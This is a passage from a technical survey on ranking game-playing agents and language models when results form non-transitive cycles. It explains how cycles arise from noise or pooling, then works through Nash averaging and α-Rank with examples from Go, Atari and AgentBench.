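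The chess result is consistent with a narrow top, but the data contain only strong players, so they can't be used to test the middle of the scale. The method also ignores everything except the largest component. Bertrand and colleagues applied it to the earlier tables for Go and AlphaStar and found both mostly transitive. A population can therefore contain many cycles even when differences in strength explain most of its results.

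### Cycles among language models

The largest recent check for cycles among language models used Werewolf, a game in which eight players talk and vote to find the two secret werewolves among them. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games with eight models. For each pair, they counted how often each model outscored the other in a game, and drew an arrow from the one that did so more often to the other. The graph had no cycles.

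They then repeated the analysis on bootstrap samples, which are drawn at random from the same games and can include a game more than once. Samples of 31,472 games contained 0.047 cycles on average, so fewer than one in twenty had any cycle. Samples of 1,000 games averaged 2.048 cycles.

The full set of games has no cycles, so every cycle in the smaller samples came from chance. With only 1,000 games, a researcher could easily have found two cycles and concluded that the models had styles that countered one another. False cycles are most likely when several agents are close in strength. Reversing one result between neighbours in a ranking only swaps their places, so to create a cycle, chance has to reverse a result between agents further apart, or several results at once.

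Some published cycles rest on far fewer games. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) ran a tournament of language models at five board games and used a best-of-three rule to draw its graphs of wins and losses. It found cycles and took them as a sign that each model had its own strengths. But suppose that A is better than B and B is better than C, and that the better player in any pair wins 60 per cent of games, with no draws. The weaker player would still win a best-of-three match 35 per cent of the time, and the results among the three would form a cycle 23 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if every match were a coin flip.

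Wide gaps in strength, by contrast, make cycles less common. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025), 11 models debated the answers to benchmark questions. The stronger model usually won 70 to 90 per cent of the debates, and the 55 pairings produced only one marginal violation of transitivity.

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026) compares nine models by how well they can imitate one another. Model A passes against model B if B cannot reliably tell A's imitation of B from another copy of B. The paper proves that this relation is transitive under certain conditions, but in general transitivity can fail, even without cyclic dominance. For example, A may differ from B, and B from C, by slightly less than the threshold for telling them apart, while A differs from C by more than that threshold.

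### Telling style from noise and pooling

Playing more games helps to separate real cycles from noise. In Ananda Kumar's tournament of trained agents for Exploding Kittens, each pair of the top 20 agents played 500 games, and 15 per cent of the trios among them formed cycles. Each pair then played another 2,000 games. Applying the formula for cyclic trios to the published win-loss records from this second round gives 105 cycles among 1,140 trios, or 9 per cent. Many of the original cycles were therefore probably noise, and some of the remaining ones may be too.

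Noise is unlikely to explain every upset in that tournament. In 26 of the 190 pairs in the first round, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower-rated agent's win rate lay entirely above one half. If lower-rated agents were never better than their opponents, chance would produce about five such pairs at most. One agent won 76 per cent of its games against its easiest opponent but only 37 per cent against its hardest, while another stayed between 49 and 70 per cent against everyone. Not every upset implies a cycle, since Elo can also misrank agents in a transitive table.

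In the win-loss records from the second round, the top three agents beat everyone below them, and the cycles were among the other 17, which formed one strongly connected group. This resembles the upper half of a spinning top, although those three agents were all snapshots of a single training run.

Some results in Game Arena's poker tournament probably reflect a real difference in style. GPT-5 mini finished last and lost to seven models, but it won 65 per cent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. When GPT-5 mini was first to act, it opened with a raise on 98 per cent of its hands. The two Gemini models folded to such raises most often, 44 and 34 per cent of the time. Constant raising probably works only against opponents who fold a lot.

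Pooling results from different games or roles can create cycles that exist in none of them. Suppose that the better agent always wins, and that the order of strength is A, B, C in one game, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. No single game has a cycle. But if all three games count equally, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Playing more matches of each game would not remove this cycle, but analyzing each game separately would.

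Pooling can also hide cycles if they run in opposite directions and cancel out. The Werewolf graph combined all roles, although some models were noticeably weaker in particular roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, for instance, did badly as the seer, a villager who can secretly learn other players' roles. So there could be cycles within a role even though the combined graph has none.

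### Which populations need methods that handle cycles

Populations with large gaps in strength, such as a mix of old and new language models, seldom need special methods. Cycles are more likely to affect a ranking when the agents are close in strength but were trained in different ways, as in the Exploding Kittens tournament. Cycles are also likely when predictable agents play games that reward unpredictability, and in leaderboards that combine several games or roles. Near-perfect players should form few cycles, but most of the evidence for this comes from very small games and elite chess.

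Before choosing a method, researchers can resample their own games, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did, to see whether the cycles persist. The cycle among the three Go programs does poorly on this test because the value version probably won just two of its five games against Zen. Resampling those five games gives the value version a majority 32 per cent of the time, and the cycle then disappears.

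## Nash averaging

Nash averaging uses the payoff table to weight each opponent, whereas average scores and Elo ratings count every opponent equally. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed treating the table as a two-player meta-game, finding a Nash equilibrium of that game, and rating each agent by its average result against all opponents, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities.

### Computing the ratings

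The calculation starts from an antisymmetric table *A*, in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ for agent *i* against agent *j* is the negative of *A*ⱼᵢ. Win rates become antisymmetric if we subtract one half from each. Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds, which are already antisymmetric.

Two players each choose a team, which is a set of agent weights that sum to one. If the row player's weights are *p* and the column player's are *q*, the row player earns Σᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ*A*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ on average, and the column player loses the same amount. Both choose from the same agents, so neither has an advantage and the value of the game is zero.

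A linear program then finds a team that no opponent in the table can beat on average. In a linear program, the quantity to maximise and all the constraints are linear, and standard software can solve very large ones. The task here is to make *v* as large as possible, subject to

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*A*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every agent *j*, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ = 1 and *p*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The first constraint requires the team to earn at least *v* against every agent. It then earns at least *v* against every team, because its result against a team is a weighted average of its results against that team's members. The largest possible *v* is zero, the value of the game.

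Several teams may achieve this. For example, if two agents draw with each other and beat everyone else, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the greatest entropy,

*H*(*p*) = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ,

which measures how evenly a team spreads its weight. With *p* now standing for this maximum-entropy equilibrium, the rating of agent *i* is

*n*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*p*ⱼ,

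or *A*·*p* for short. It is the agent's average result against the team.

There is only one maximum-entropy equilibrium. Any blend of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, because if two teams each earn at least zero against every agent, so does any blend of them. Entropy is strictly concave, so a half-and-half blend of two different teams has more entropy than their average. If two different equilibria shared the greatest entropy, their half-and-half blend would have even more, which is impossible. Lanctot and colleagues give a version of this proof and add that both players have the same team because the game is symmetric.

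The argument does not hold for general-sum games. In the concert example, blending the two equilibria by having each person toss a coin does not give a third equilibrium, because the person who prefers Bach would do better by always going to Bach.

### Weights are different from ratings

An agent's weight in the team and its rating are easy to confuse. No agent beats the team on average, so every rating is zero or negative. The team's average result against itself, Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*n*ᵢ, must be exactly zero. None of the terms in that sum is positive, so each of them has to be zero, and any agent with a positive weight must have a rating of zero. An agent with 60 per cent of the weight therefore ties for first place with an agent that has 1 per cent. (The paper's appendix prints the condition for an equilibrium as *A*·*p* ≥ 0, but the worked examples follow the sign used here.)

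If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and the others are rated only on their results against it. This corrects Elo's ranking in the example where it puts B above A, even though A wins 65 per cent of its games against both B and C. Nash averaging puts A first with a rating of zero. But B and C tie at −0.15, even though B always beats C, because only their games against A count.

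### The three Go programs

For the three Go programs, the table of win rates minus one half is:

| | Value | Policy | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Policy** | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Zen** | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |

All three programs must have some weight. If one had none, the equilibrium would consist of the stronger of the other two alone, and the missing program would beat it. All three ratings are therefore zero. Writing *x*, *y* and *z* for the weights of the value version, the policy version and Zen, we need

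0.2*y* − 0.1*z* = 0, −0.2*x* + 0.5*z* = 0 and 0.1*x* − 0.5*y* = 0.

These give *z* = 2*y* and *x* = 5*y*, and since the weights add up to one, *y* = 1/8.

| | Average win rate | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | 0.55 | 0.625 | 0 |
| **Policy** | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0 |
| **Zen** | 0.30 | 0.250 | 0 |

The policy version has the best average but the smallest weight, because in a cycle of three, each agent's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Zen beats the value version by just 0.1, so the team needs only a small amount of the policy version to counter Zen. The policy version beats Zen by the widest margin, so the team needs plenty of the value version to counter the policy version. The weights are the proportions of a balanced team and should not be read as a ranking of strength.

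The resulting ranking is a three-way tie, which is reasonable for a cycle but less informative than the table. The ranking also depends on who else is in the population. If the full AlphaGo were added, it would receive all the weight, because it wins at least 99 per cent of its games against each of the three. Their ratings would then fall between −0.49 and −0.50, and their order would depend on how often each beat AlphaGo.

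### Win rates or log-odds

The choice of payoff makes a large difference when the table contains a perfect score. With log-odds, the weights depend on which number replaces the policy version's win rate of 1.0 against Zen:

| Replacement for 1.0 | Value | Policy | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.95** | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **0.99** | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| **0.999** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

As the replacement approaches 1, the value version's weight also approaches 1, although it usually loses to Zen. A handful of games is too few to tell whether the policy version's true win rate is 95 or 99.9 per cent, so the data do not determine how close to 1 the replacement should be.

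Using win rates also guarantees that the equilibrium team wins at least half of its games against every agent, whereas using log-odds guarantees only that the team's average log-odds against each agent are at least zero. The log-odds team for a replacement of 0.99 wins about 58 per cent of its games against the policy version but only 46 per cent against Zen. Win rates are therefore the better choice if the number of games won is what matters. Their ratings are also easier to read, since a rating of −0.1 means the agent wins 40 per cent of its games against the team.

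Voting theorists call an equilibrium computed from win margins a maximal lottery. Marris and colleagues note that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this idea, extended to any two-player zero-sum payoffs.

### Why copies make no difference

To show clone invariance, Balduzzi and colleagues return to the three agents that beat each other in a circle 99 per cent of the time. They add a second copy of C, which gives the following table of log-odds:

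| | A | B | C₁ | C₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **C₁** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **C₂** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 |

Let *a* and *b* be the weights of A and B, and let *c* be the combined weight of C₁ and C₂. The two columns for C are identical, so each agent's result against the team depends only on *c*, not on how the copies share it. For the team to be an equilibrium, no rating may be positive. A's rating is 4.6(*b* − *c*), so *b* ≤ *c*. B's is 4.6(*c* − *a*), so *c* ≤ *a*. The copies' rating is 4.6(*a* − *b*), so *a* ≤ *b*. Therefore *a* = *b* = *c* = 1/3, as before the copy was added.

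Any division of C's third between the two copies gives an equilibrium. Nash averaging uses the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, which divides the third equally, so A and B each get a weight of 1/3 and each copy of C gets 1/6. Every rating is still zero, whereas adding the copy put B first by average log-odds.

The same reasoning applies to any table with a single equilibrium. Splitting an agent's weight among its copies turns an equilibrium of the old table into one of the new table, and adding the copies' weights together turns it back. Neither step changes any agent's rating. With four copies of the value version in the Go table, each copy has a weight of about 0.16, and the policy version and Zen keep their weights of 0.125 and 0.25.

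Copies can still affect the maximum-entropy choice if a table has several equilibria. Suppose that A and B draw with each other, A beats C 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 80 per cent of the time. Every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy one gives them half each, so C's rating is −(0.1 + 0.3)/2 = −0.20. If somebody enters a second copy of B, the maximum-entropy equilibrium gives A and each copy of B one third. B's total share rises to two thirds, and C's rating falls to −0.23. A and B are still tied at the top, but in a larger population this kind of shift could reorder the agents below them. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that equilibria carry over when an agent is copied, but they do not check whether the maximum-entropy choice does.

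Such cases require exact ties, which are unusual in tables with many games per pair but can easily occur in tables with only a few. Some imperfection of this sort is unavoidable. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) proves that any solution method that satisfies three conditions must return all the Nash equilibria of a game and nothing else. Roughly, the conditions are that only the consequences of an action matter, so clones are interchangeable; that a solution shared by two games also solves a blend of them; and that players avoid clearly inferior actions. A rule that picks one equilibrium from several must therefore break at least one of them.

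### Sudden jumps in the weights

Balduzzi and colleagues use another three-agent example to show how abruptly the equilibrium can change. They add a small amount ε of a transitive table, in which A is better than B and B is better than C, to a purely cyclic table:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 + ε | −1 + 2ε |
| **B** | −1 − ε | 0 | 1 + ε |
| **C** | 1 − 2ε | −1 − ε | 0 |

The row averages are ε for A, zero for B and −ε for C. As long as ε is below one half, C beats A and the cycle remains. The rule for three-agent cycles then gives weights of (1 + ε)/3 to A, (1 − 2ε)/3 to B and (1 + ε)/3 to C. A and C therefore tie for the largest weight, although A has the best average and C the worst. Once ε passes one half, A beats both of the others and takes all the weight.

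| | ε = 0.49 | ε = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's win rate against C** | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| **Weights of A, B and C** | 0.497, 0.007, 0.497 | 1, 0, 0 |
| **Ratings of A, B and C** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

Changing the result between A and C by one percentage point ends the cycle. C's weight falls from almost one half to zero, but its rating barely moves. B falls from a tie for first to far behind, although its own results have hardly changed. Its new rating corresponds to winning about 18 per cent of its games against A.

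The Go table is just as fragile, since the value version probably played only five games against Zen. If it had won one more of them, it would have beaten both of the other programs and received all the weight. Zen's rating would have fallen from zero to −0.1 and the policy version's to −0.2, so the three-way tie would have become a complete ranking.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker form of continuity. If every entry in the measured table is within δ of its true value, no opponent in the population can earn more than δ against the equilibrium team in the true game. For example, if every measured win rate is accurate to within five percentage points, the team's true win rate against any agent in the table is at least 45 per cent. This is reassuring for someone who plans to use the team, but less helpful to someone publishing a ranking, because the weights and ratings can jump even when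 the team's guarantee hardly changes.

### Agents against tasks

Nash averaging also works for agents that attempt tasks instead of playing each other. The table *S* then has a row for each agent and a column for each task. One player chooses weights on the agents to maximize the average score, and the other chooses weights on the tasks to minimize it. An agent's rating is its average score under the task weights. A task's difficulty is the negative of the agents' average score on it under the agent weights. Balduzzi and colleagues use a symmetric game in which each player chooses both agents and tasks, but Lanctot and colleagues prove that the simpler game above gives the same answer.

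A small example from the 2018 paper shows what this does to redundant tasks. Agents A, B and C have the following scores, where task 3b is a minor variant of task 3:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 |
| **B** | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 |
| **C** | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 |

On the first three tasks, A has the best average (86) and C the worst (84). Adding task 3b puts C first with 87.5 and A last with 83.75. Solving the game gives task 1 a weight of 23/33 and task 3 a weight of 10/33, with or without task 3b. With these weights, A and C tie at 85.06 and B has 85. Task 3b, the near-copy, gets no weight and so doesn't affect the result. Task 2 also gets no weight, although it is quite different from the others and is A's best task.

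Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging mainly to the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 video games that researchers use to test learning agents. They collected published scores for 20 entrants on 54 games. Most of the entrants were learning agents, but they also included a human baseline and a player that pressed buttons at random. Because Atari games award points on very different scales, the researchers rescaled the scores on each game to lie between zero and one.

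The human tied for first with four other entrants, at a rating of 0.354, and had the largest weight, 0.328. On a plain average over the games, the human scored 0.470 and the best agent 0.755. Only five games had any weight: Double Dunk (0.318), Centipede (0.287), Private Eye (0.215), Asterix (0.133) and Montezuma's Revenge (about 0.05). Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that agents had not yet surpassed humans on Atari. They thought the collection had too many games that suited the agents of the time and too few that tested specifically human skills. They used whichever equilibrium their solver returned rather than computing the maximum-entropy one.

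That finding applies to the agents of 2018. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. Such an agent outscores the human under any weighting of the games, so the human could no longer tie for first. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to reach this level, while the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) needed 390 million.

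The human benchmark is modest, however. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), the usual baseline comes from a beginner. On a scale where random play scores 0 and that baseline scores 100, the median human world record is about 4,400. Agents trained for a single game also remain ahead of general-purpose models. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on 20 Atari games. Specialised agents were available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of those.

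### Ties, ignored tasks and an imaginary adversary

Lanctot and colleagues repeated the Atari analysis with eight learning agents on 54 games. One agent, Rainbow, outscored each of the other seven on more games than it lost. Nash averaging nevertheless put it in a four-way tie. The method gave weight to only four games (Assault, Boxing, Breakout and Venture), so the other 50 had no effect on the ratings.

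They found the same pattern in AgentBench, a set of eight tasks on which its creators had tested 25 language models in 2023. GPT-4 came first in every task except online shopping. Nash averaging gave that task a weight of 0.865 and house-holding tasks the remaining 0.135. Under these weights, GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

When the equilibrium is unique, the number of tasks it uses always equals the number of agents tied for first. The 2018 analysis had five tied entrants and used five games, the later one had four agents and four games, and AgentBench had two models and two tasks. If *k* agents tie, the task weights must satisfy *k* − 1 equations that make those agents' scores equal and one that makes the weights add up to one. These *k* equations can determine at most *k* unknown weights, so with eight agents, a unique equilibrium can use at most eight tasks, even if the benchmark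 contains thousands.

To test how much the outcome depends on who takes part, Lanctot and colleagues also added a human and a random player to the eight Atari agents. The result was again a four-way tie, but the human took the place of one of the agents in the tie, and Breakout was the only game to have weight both times. The random player could affect the result only through rescaling, because a player rated below the top never changes the equilibrium as long as the other players' scores stay the same. If the lowest and highest scores on each game set the scale, as in the 2018 analysis, a random player can shift the scale of every game on which it comes last. Lanctot and colleagues found that without any rescaling, all the weight would fall on Skiing, where scores are below −10,000.

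Balduzzi and colleagues foresaw several of these problems. They wrote that Nash averaging is only as good as its data and overlooks any difference between tasks that does not affect the agents in the table, so they recommended it for large and diverse collections of agents and tasks. They also accepted that it takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. They called Nash "a harsh master" because it evaluates agents against the hardest opposition in the table.

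This last problem is more serious when nobody is deliberately choosing the opposition. A poker player who announces a strategy can expect opponents to pick the best reply, so it makes sense to judge the strategy by its worst results. Nobody picks Atari games or office tasks to make a particular agent do badly. Someone who wants to use a language model for all eight AgentBench tasks would learn more from GPT-4's seven first places than from a tie based mostly on shopping. The objections are therefore weaker for agents that play each other than for agents that attempt tasks. Many ties between agents may reflect a real cycle in the table, although chance results can also produce such ties.

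### Smoother equilibria and other remedies

One way to avoid sudden jumps is to let the players respond less sharply. In a logit equilibrium, each agent's weight is proportional to exp(*n*ᵢ/τ), where *n*ᵢ is its rating against the team and τ is the temperature. At very high temperatures, the weights are nearly equal and the ratings are close to ordinary averages. As the temperature approaches zero, the team approaches a Nash equilibrium. At temperatures in between, a small change in the table causes only a small change in the weights. Adding τ times the entropy of each player's weights to that player's payoff produces the same team, so researchers also call this an entropy-regularised equilibrium.

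This breaks the tie between the Go programs, but the ranking depends on the temperature. With τ = 0.1 and the win-rate table, the weights are 0.56 for the value version, 0.28 for the policy version and 0.16 for Zen, and the ratings are 0.04, −0.03 and −0.08. Solving for the temperatures at which two programs swap places gives three different rankings:

| Temperature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
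| **Above 0.49** | Policy | Value | Zen |
| **0.04 to 0.49** | Value | Policy | Zen |
| **Below 0.04** | Value | Zen | Policy |

The table of results does not favour any of these temperatures, so a user who wants a complete ranking has to choose one.

A second drawback is that copies of an agent affect the result again. Balduzzi and colleagues already noted that smoothed equilibria of this kind are more stable but not clone-invariant. At high temperatures every entrant has a nearly equal weight, so an agent entered three times has almost three times the total weight of an agent entered once. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* replaces ordinary entropy with "affinity entropy", which accounts for how similar the results of any two entrants are. Affinity entropy is highest when each group of identical entrants has the same total weight, however many members the group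 has.

The researchers tested this on 17 language models and 500 prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first in the equilibrium ranking with affinity entropy even after they added 500 of the copied prompts that lowered its Elo rating. Ordinary entropy did not give stable rankings in the same test. But a small set of prompts that separate the leading models still had most of the influence, so affinity entropy does not solve the problem of ignored tasks.

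Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, address both stability and user control. They want to identify which agents users prefer for a given prompt or task, and they treat every agent with a positive weight as a winner, so a tie is an acceptable answer. Each player in their game incurs a penalty, for example (λ/2)Σᵢ*p*ᵢ² + Σᵢ*c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the weight on agent *i* and *c*ᵢ is the cost of using it. The squared term makes the equilibrium unique and limits how far it can move when the table changes, more tightly for larger λ. The linear term lets users shift weight away from expensive models. However, the squared term also favours copied agents. An agent with weight *w* contributes *w*² to the sum, while two copies with weight *w*/2 each contribute a total of *w*²/2, so the pair can hold more weight for the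 same penalty.

*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to incomparable scores and defines an equilibrium that needs only rankings. For each choice the other player might make, a player ranks its own options. Each ranking counts as a vote, weighted by how likely the other player is to make that choice, and a voting rule picks the best response. In a game between agents and Atari games, the agents' order on Skiing would matter but the size of their scores would not, so the scores would not need rescaling. Gemp and colleagues apply the method to agents in the Arcade Learning Environment. The main drawback is computational, because under some voting rules even a game between two players with directly conflicting aims is no longer zero-sum, and a linear program may not solve it.

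## α-Rank: ranking agents by simulated evolution

Nash averaging works for two-player zero-sum tables. Games with more players, or with payoffs that do not add up to zero, can have several unrelated equilibria, and finding even one can take a computer far too long. Omidshafiei and colleagues designed α-Rank to produce a single ranking in these games too. It simulates players who copy successful agents and scores each agent by how long it stays in use, which avoids having to find an equilibrium.

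### How a newcomer takes over

The simplest version of α-Rank is for symmetric two-player games, such as the Go meta-game. It starts with a simulated population of *m* members, typically 50, who all use the same agent σ. One member then switches at random to another agent τ, becoming what biologists call a mutant.

From then on, the members imitate each other. At each step, α-Rank draws two members at random. If they use different agents, the first may switch to the second's agent, depending on their payoffs. If the first uses τ and the second uses σ, the probability of switching is

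1 / (1 + e^(α(*f*τ − *f*σ))),

where *f*τ is τ's average payoff against σ and *f*σ is σ's against τ. This is the same logistic curve that Elo uses to predict results. The number α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. When α is zero, members copy each other on the toss of a coin. When α is large, they nearly always adopt the better agent and almost never the worse one.

Let Δ = *f*τ − *f*σ be the newcomer's advantage. For win rates, this is twice the margin used in Nash averaging, so an agent that wins 60 per cent of its games has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The number of members using τ goes up or down by one at a time. Whatever that number is, a loss is e^(−αΔ) times as likely as a gain. The newcomer is therefore like a gambler who starts with one chip and bets one chip at a time, always at the same odds, until he has either all *m* chips or none. Writing *r* for e^(−αΔ), the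 probability that τ takes over the whole simulated population is

ρ = 1 / (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*m*−1)) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−*m*αΔ)).

This is the fixation probability. If the two agents are evenly matched, every term in the sum is 1 and the newcomer takes over with probability 1/*m*.

Suppose everyone uses AlphaGo's value version and one member switches to Zen, which wins 60 per cent of their games. With α = 1 and *m* = 50, Zen takes over with probability 0.18, nine times the 0.02 expected if the two programs were equal. If everyone uses Zen and one member switches to the value version, the value version takes over about once in 100,000 attempts.

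### From takeovers to scores

α-Rank assumes that mutants are so rare that each one has either taken over or died out before the next appears. The simulated population then almost always uses a single agent, and one can describe its history as a sequence of takeovers. If there are *n* agents, each of the other *n* − 1 is equally likely to be the next mutant. The probability of moving from σ to τ after one mutation is thus

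*C*στ = ρστ / (*n* − 1),

where ρστ is the probability that τ takes over from σ. The probability of staying with σ is one minus the sum of these terms. The table of these probabilities is the transition matrix.

Every fixation probability is positive, even if tiny, so the process can get from any agent to any other. The process therefore has exactly one stationary distribution π, which satisfies π*C* = π. An agent's α-Rank score is its entry in π, the proportion of time that the simulated population spends with that agent in the long run. Marris and colleagues call this a mass rating because the score is itself a probability.

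For the three Go programs at α = 1, Zen takes over from the value version with probability 0.181, the value version takes over from the policy version with probability 0.330, and the policy version takes over from Zen with probability 0.632. Takeovers in the other direction are unlikely enough to ignore. The simulated population therefore goes round the cycle, and the time it spends with each program is inversely proportional to the probability of leaving it. The reciprocals of these probabilities are 5.52 for the value version, 3.03 for the policy version and 1.58 for Zen. Dividing each by their total gives scores of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16.

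Repeating the calculation for other values of α, with takeovers in both directions included, gives:

| α | Value | Policy | Zen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| **0.1** | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| **1** | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| **10** | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| **Limit of large α** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When α is below about 0.04, the policy version ranks first, as it does by average win rate. At such low values of α, copying depends only weakly on payoffs, so an agent's score rises roughly in proportion to the sum of its advantages over the others.

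At α = 1, the value version ranks first because it loses only narrowly to the one program that beats it, so it stays in use longest. Zen ranks last because it loses every game to the policy version. Nash averaging also gives the value version the largest weight, but that weight depends on the result between the other two programs, whereas an α-Rank score depends mainly on how badly an agent loses to the one that beats it. As a result, the two methods rank Zen and the policy version in opposite orders.

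### The limit of large α

As α grows, a newcomer with any advantage becomes almost certain to take over, and one with any disadvantage almost certain to die out. The size of the advantage no longer matters, so winning 51 per cent of games counts as much as winning all of them. The Go scores therefore converge to a three-way tie.

As α goes to infinity, α-Rank depends only on the response graph. In the one-population version, this graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent that beats or draws with it. A sink component is a group of points in which the arrows lead from any member to any other and none lead out, so a simulated population that enters the group can't leave. Omidshafiei and colleagues define a Markov-Conley chain as a random process that moves among the members of one sink component, taking every improving switch with equal probability and every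 switch between tied agents with a smaller one. They prove that the α-Rank process becomes this chain in the limit, with switches between tied agents 1/*m* times as likely as improving ones.

With one simulated population, the graph always has exactly one sink component, because at least one arrow connects every pair of agents. If one agent beats all the others, it forms the sink component alone and scores 1. Agents outside the sink component score 0, however well they did on average.

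The advantage of the limit is that the scale of the payoffs doesn't matter, so win rates and log-odds give the same arrows even though they lead to different Nash weights. The disadvantage is that α-Rank ignores useful information about margins. In Omidshafiei and colleagues' example of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, the Nash weights are 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but the limiting α-Rank scores are still one third each.

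The limit also doesn't remove the sudden jumps that affect Nash averaging. With one more win against Zen, the value version's limiting score would have risen from 0.33 to 1. A small α softens the jump, and at α = 0.1 the same win raises the score only from 0.49 to 0.70. When there are few games, the main danger is reversed arrows. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) calculate how many games are enough to avoid them.

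The scores are also a poor guide to how often to use each agent in a mixture. Someone who picked one of the three Go programs at random, with the limiting scores of one third each as probabilities, would lose 60 per cent of games to an opponent who always used the policy version. Someone who used the Nash probabilities instead would win half of their games, on average, against each of the three.

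### One simulated population for each player

For games with different roles or more than two players, α-Rank simulates a separate population for each player. Its state is a combination of agents, one per player. A mutant appears in only one population at a time, so the advantage Δ is the difference between that player's payoff with the new agent and with the old one, against the same opponents. The response graph has a point for every combination and an arrow wherever one player does at least as well by switching agents.

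For example, if three players have four agents each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. From any combination, each player can switch to three other agents, so there are nine possible switches, all equally likely to be the next mutation.

In this version, each score belongs to a combination, so how often a player uses a particular agent is the sum of the scores for the combinations in which that player uses it. If the two players in the Go meta-game have separate populations, the limiting score is 1/9 for each of the nine pairings, including those in which both players use the same program. Each player therefore uses each program a third of the time, as in the one-population version. The two versions need not agree at smaller values of α, because they compare different payoffs. Zen's chance of taking over from the value version depends on the games between those two when there is one population,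 but on how each does against the other player's current program when there are two.

The roles in α-Rank can also be filled by agents and tasks. Lanctot and colleagues, who rank agents by voting across games, note that earlier researchers applied α-Rank to a game of this kind, which required them to put the scores for different tasks on a common scale.

With more than one population, there can be several sink components, such as going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together in the concert example. If α were infinite, the process would never leave the first one it reached, and the scores would depend on where it started. α-Rank therefore needs a small chance of moves that make a player worse off.

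Rowland and colleagues describe two ways of providing this chance. The first makes α large but finite, and the second slightly perturbs the limiting matrix, for instance by giving every worsening switch the same tiny probability. In the concert example, both methods give each of the two sink components a score of one half. But suppose both people prefer Bach, so that going to Bach together is worth 3 to each and going to Stravinsky together is worth 2. With a finite α, leaving Bach is then much less likely than leaving Stravinsky. With 50 members per population, the Bach combination's score is e^(49α) times the Stravinsky combination's, so Bach gets nearly all of the score even at α = 1. The second method ignores the sizes of the losses and still gives each combination one half. Anyone reporting α-Rank scores for a game with several sink components should therefore say which method they used.

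### Copies and near-copies

α-Rank is not clone-invariant. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that each scores one third in the limit, and somebody enters a second copy of C. The simulated population now leaves A twice as quickly as before, because a mutant using either copy of C can take over from it. Let *a* and *b* be the scores of A and B, and *c* the combined score of the two copies. In the long run, the simulated population must leave each agent as often as it arrives, which gives

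2*a* = *b*, *b* = *c* and *c* = 2*a*.

The scores are therefore 0.2 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for each copy of C. B, which beats the copies, now comes first. Takeovers between the two copies do not affect the result because they cancel out.

With *k* copies of C, A and each copy score 1/(2*k* + 1) and B scores *k*/(2*k* + 1). As the number of copies rises, B's score approaches one half and A's approaches zero. In the Go example, Zen ranks first with a score of 0.4 once there are two copies of the value version, whereas ranking by average win rate requires seven copies to put Zen first.

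An added agent can have the same effect without being an exact copy. Suppose A, B and C each win 90 per cent of their games against the agent they beat, and a weaker version of A, called D, is added. D wins 40 per cent of its games against A, 60 per cent against B and 5 per cent against C. It does worse than A against every opponent, but it beats B, so there is an arrow from B to D and D joins the sink component. The limiting scores are 0.4 for C, 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for D. Nash averaging would leave A, B and C tied at zero and give D a rating of −0.15.

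However, copies cannot change which original agents have a positive limiting score. A copy has the same arrows as its original, plus a two-way arrow for the tie between them, so it is in the sink component exactly when the original is. Researchers can therefore ignore exact copies if they only want to know which agents survive, but not if they publish the scores.

### Choosing α

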